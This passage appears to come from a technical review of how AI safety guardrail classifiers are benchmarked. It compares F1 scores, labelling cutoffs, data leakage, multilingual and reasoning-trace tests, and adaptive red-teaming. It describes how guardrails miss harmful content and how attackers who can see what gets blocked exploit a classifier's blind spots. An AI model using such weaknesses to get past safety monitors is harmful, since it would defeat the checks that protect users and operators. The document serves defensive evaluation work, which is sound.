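*TRACE*, a benchmark in English and Chinese, includes several of the same guardrails. Its prompt test gives a very different picture:

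| Guardrail | F1 in Harsh and colleagues | F1 on TRACE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 75.6% | 88.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 76.1% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 38.0% | 87.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 58.6% | 49.4% |

ShieldGemma leads gpt-oss-safeguard by 21 points on one benchmark and trails it by 38 on the other. Much of the difference comes from what each benchmark counts as harmful. Harsh and colleagues took most of their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. A sentence can be rude without asking for anything dangerous, so a guardrail designed to stop dangerous requests may be following its own policy correctly when it lets that sentence through.

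Profanity is the clearest example of a guardrail missing content that its policy doesn't cover. Llama Guard's category list doesn't include profanity, and Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of it, while the Nemotron guardrail, which lists it among 23 categories, caught 85%. Policy can't explain every miss, though, because Llama Guard 4 also missed 67% of hate speech, which is on Llama Guard's list.

A policy-conditioned classifier has no fixed list of categories, so its score depends on the policy the tester writes. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its own 2022 moderation dataset using its internal policies, one of which it adapted to account for later changes, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested its guardrail with the labelling standards used for its own training data. Neither test shows how well the classifier would follow another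 operator's rules.

Labels can affect scores as much as policies do. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 31,583 of the 43,393 "unsafe" labels come from an automatic toxicity scorer with a cutoff of 0.5. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.3, 91% of the prompts counted as unsafe and Qwen3Guard's precision was 96.5%. When they raised it to 0.7, only 24.5% counted as unsafe and its precision was 33.8%, although its verdicts hadn't changed. The top three guardrails stayed in the same order throughout, so the ranking depends less on the cutoff than the scores do.

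A guardrail's measured performance also depends on its threshold for calling content unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's middle level, "controversial", as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have dropped to 46.75% and its rank from first to tenth. *Agent Safety From Within* reports a similar effect on agent records, where the gap between Qwen3Guard's precision and recall averaged 0.90 across six benchmarks under its released settings. Comparing guardrails at the same false-positive rate avoids most of this problem. *Exstill* (2026) reports a developer's own test on 72,229 items in six languages. The developer's 4-billion-parameter guardrail came within a point of Qwen3Guard's F1 on harm but wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless items.

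The wording around the prompt can change a guardrail's result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guardrails with seven instruction templates each. Accuracy varied by one percentage point for Qwen3Guard and by almost 21 for the small ShieldGemma. Two guardrails wrote a chatbot's reply instead of a verdict in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases. Harsh and colleagues left failed verdicts out of their scores, but an operator should count them because a live application has to pass or block those items.

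A guardrail's training data may also include the examples later used to test it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* marks an NVIDIA guardrail's scores on Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset, as affected by such a leak. That guardrail scored 0.87 on Aegis prompts and 0.51 on ToxicChat. The leak could explain the gap, but ToxicChat may also be harder, since a PolyGuard model without the mark scored 0.85 and 0.44. Outsiders often can't check for leaks, because some developers don't publish their training examples.

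Rankings by category are even less reliable. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares guardrails only on safe-or-unsafe decisions because each developer defines the categories differently. Each comparison also includes different models. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets assembled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but Granite Guardian came fifth in the ranking by Harsh and colleagues.

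### African languages

The benchmarks above give almost no information about the emptier parts of a coverage table. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu, with 982 to 1,000 test prompts in each. They had a language model write scenarios set in particular countries, then two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and corrected their machine translations.

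Nearly half of the guardrail models had an F1 of 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. About half the prompts were unsafe, so this is hardly better than chance. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the other guardrails erred mostly by flagging harmless ones. An operator can't tell from the F1 alone which of these problems their users will have.

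General language models did better than the dedicated guardrails, and one 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages averaged 90.6%. Azime and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter encoder that was competitive with much larger guardrails. They tested it on scenarios it hadn't trained on, but the same process produced the training and test scenarios, so it may do less well on messages that people write themselves. The prompts are also translations from English, and real users may mix languages or use slang that a translation wouldn't contain.

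The study also found that, in African languages, the protected models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would therefore overstate the models' safety. An existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70% F1, while one trained on the study's new data scored above 90%.

### Reasoning traces and long conversations

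Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. An operator who shows the reasoning to users needs to check it too. *TRACE* tested 18 guardrails on 5,000 examples, each containing a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final answer. The traces and answers came from four models, two of them altered to refuse rarely. Average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning.

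Some guardrails' scores drop more between prompts and reasoning than the averages suggest. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on reasoning, whereas the best guardrail on reasoning, the larger YuFeng-XGuard, dropped only from 88.3% to 84.3%. A strong score on prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict a strong score on reasoning. Three language models voted on the labels, and people intervened only when no model in the majority had quoted real text to support its verdict. If those models make the same mistakes about reasoning, the scores will reflect those mistakes.

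*TRACE* also tested whether three families of guardrails could identify the passage that justified a verdict. The passages they picked never overlapped the reference passages by more than 15%. Reviewers who rely on a guardrail's explanation to find the harmful part of a long text will often look at the wrong passage.

Long conversations are a separate test again, because a request may become harmful only over several messages. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tuned three guardrails on 779 conversations averaging about ten user messages. One version of each trained on the full text. Other versions trained on a compressed form that kept only the user's messages, as a list, and cut the length from over 3,000 tokens to under 300. Kim then measured recall on a benchmark of 2,037 harmful conversations:

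| Guardrail | Full text | List with hyphens | List with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |

Kim emphasises that Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% when conversations were compressed to about a twentieth of their length. That result looks fragile, because replacing the hyphens in the compressed text with numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's recall by 60 points, and compression made the other two guardrails worse. Recall alone also can't show whether Qwen3Guard got better at detecting threats or just flags any list with hyphens, so an operator who tries compression should also test harmless conversations in the same format. On the full text, recall varied by 44 points across the three guardrails, which is reason enough to report results for long conversations separately.

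### People who adapt

All of these tests use fixed examples, and a guardrail can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Young compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard got 91.0% of the public prompts right and 33.8% (plus or minus about eight points) of the new ones.

Training on the public prompts could explain the drop, but Young acknowledges that this isn't proven. The new prompts may just be harder, since Young wrote them to look for weaknesses. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also differs between the two sets, and 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. This difference in mix accounts for most of the 26-point drop that Young reports for Llama Guard 3, which caught only 22% of harmful prompts overall, so its 25% accuracy on the new set is about what one would expect. The mix doesn't account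 for the drop in Qwen3Guard, which caught 82% of harmful prompts overall. The study's listed sources also add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445.

Young concludes that the size of this drop should be the main measure of a guardrail. This measure would reward the wrong models, because a guardrail that guessed at random would show no drop if both sets had the same mix of prompts. Recall on new examples at a fixed false-positive rate is a better measure.

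Even new examples are fixed once they are written, but a person who wants a harmful answer can see what the guardrail blocks and try something else. Suppose two guardrails each catch 95% of a test set. The first misses items scattered across many kinds of request, and the second misses every item of one kind. A person who discovers the second guardrail's weakness can use it every time, so its recall on that person's requests is zero despite its 95% score.

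In red-teaming, people look for such weaknesses and adapt their attacks as they go. The exercise measures how much effort a failure takes, so the testers need to log their attempts and hours, and the operator has to define a failure before they start. The definition should exclude trivial successes, as Anthropic's did. The operator should also record what the testers could see, because someone who can read the classifier's scores will work faster than an ordinary user.

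The sample-size problem also applies to hours of testing. If testers find nothing in 300 hours, the true rate could still be one failure per 100 hours, even if future attackers are no better than the testers. Skilled people with automated tools may be much better, as they were against Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

Outside testers are useful because they don't share the developers' assumptions about where the system is weak and have less reason to stop early. They should attack the whole deployed system, not just the classifier. The operator can add each successful attack to the coverage table and use it to check whether a later update brings the weakness back. But once the classifier has trained on those attacks, catching them shows only that it has learned them. The operator should therefore repeat the outside testing after each change to the classifier, the protected model or the software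 between them, and leave the testers free to try new attacks.
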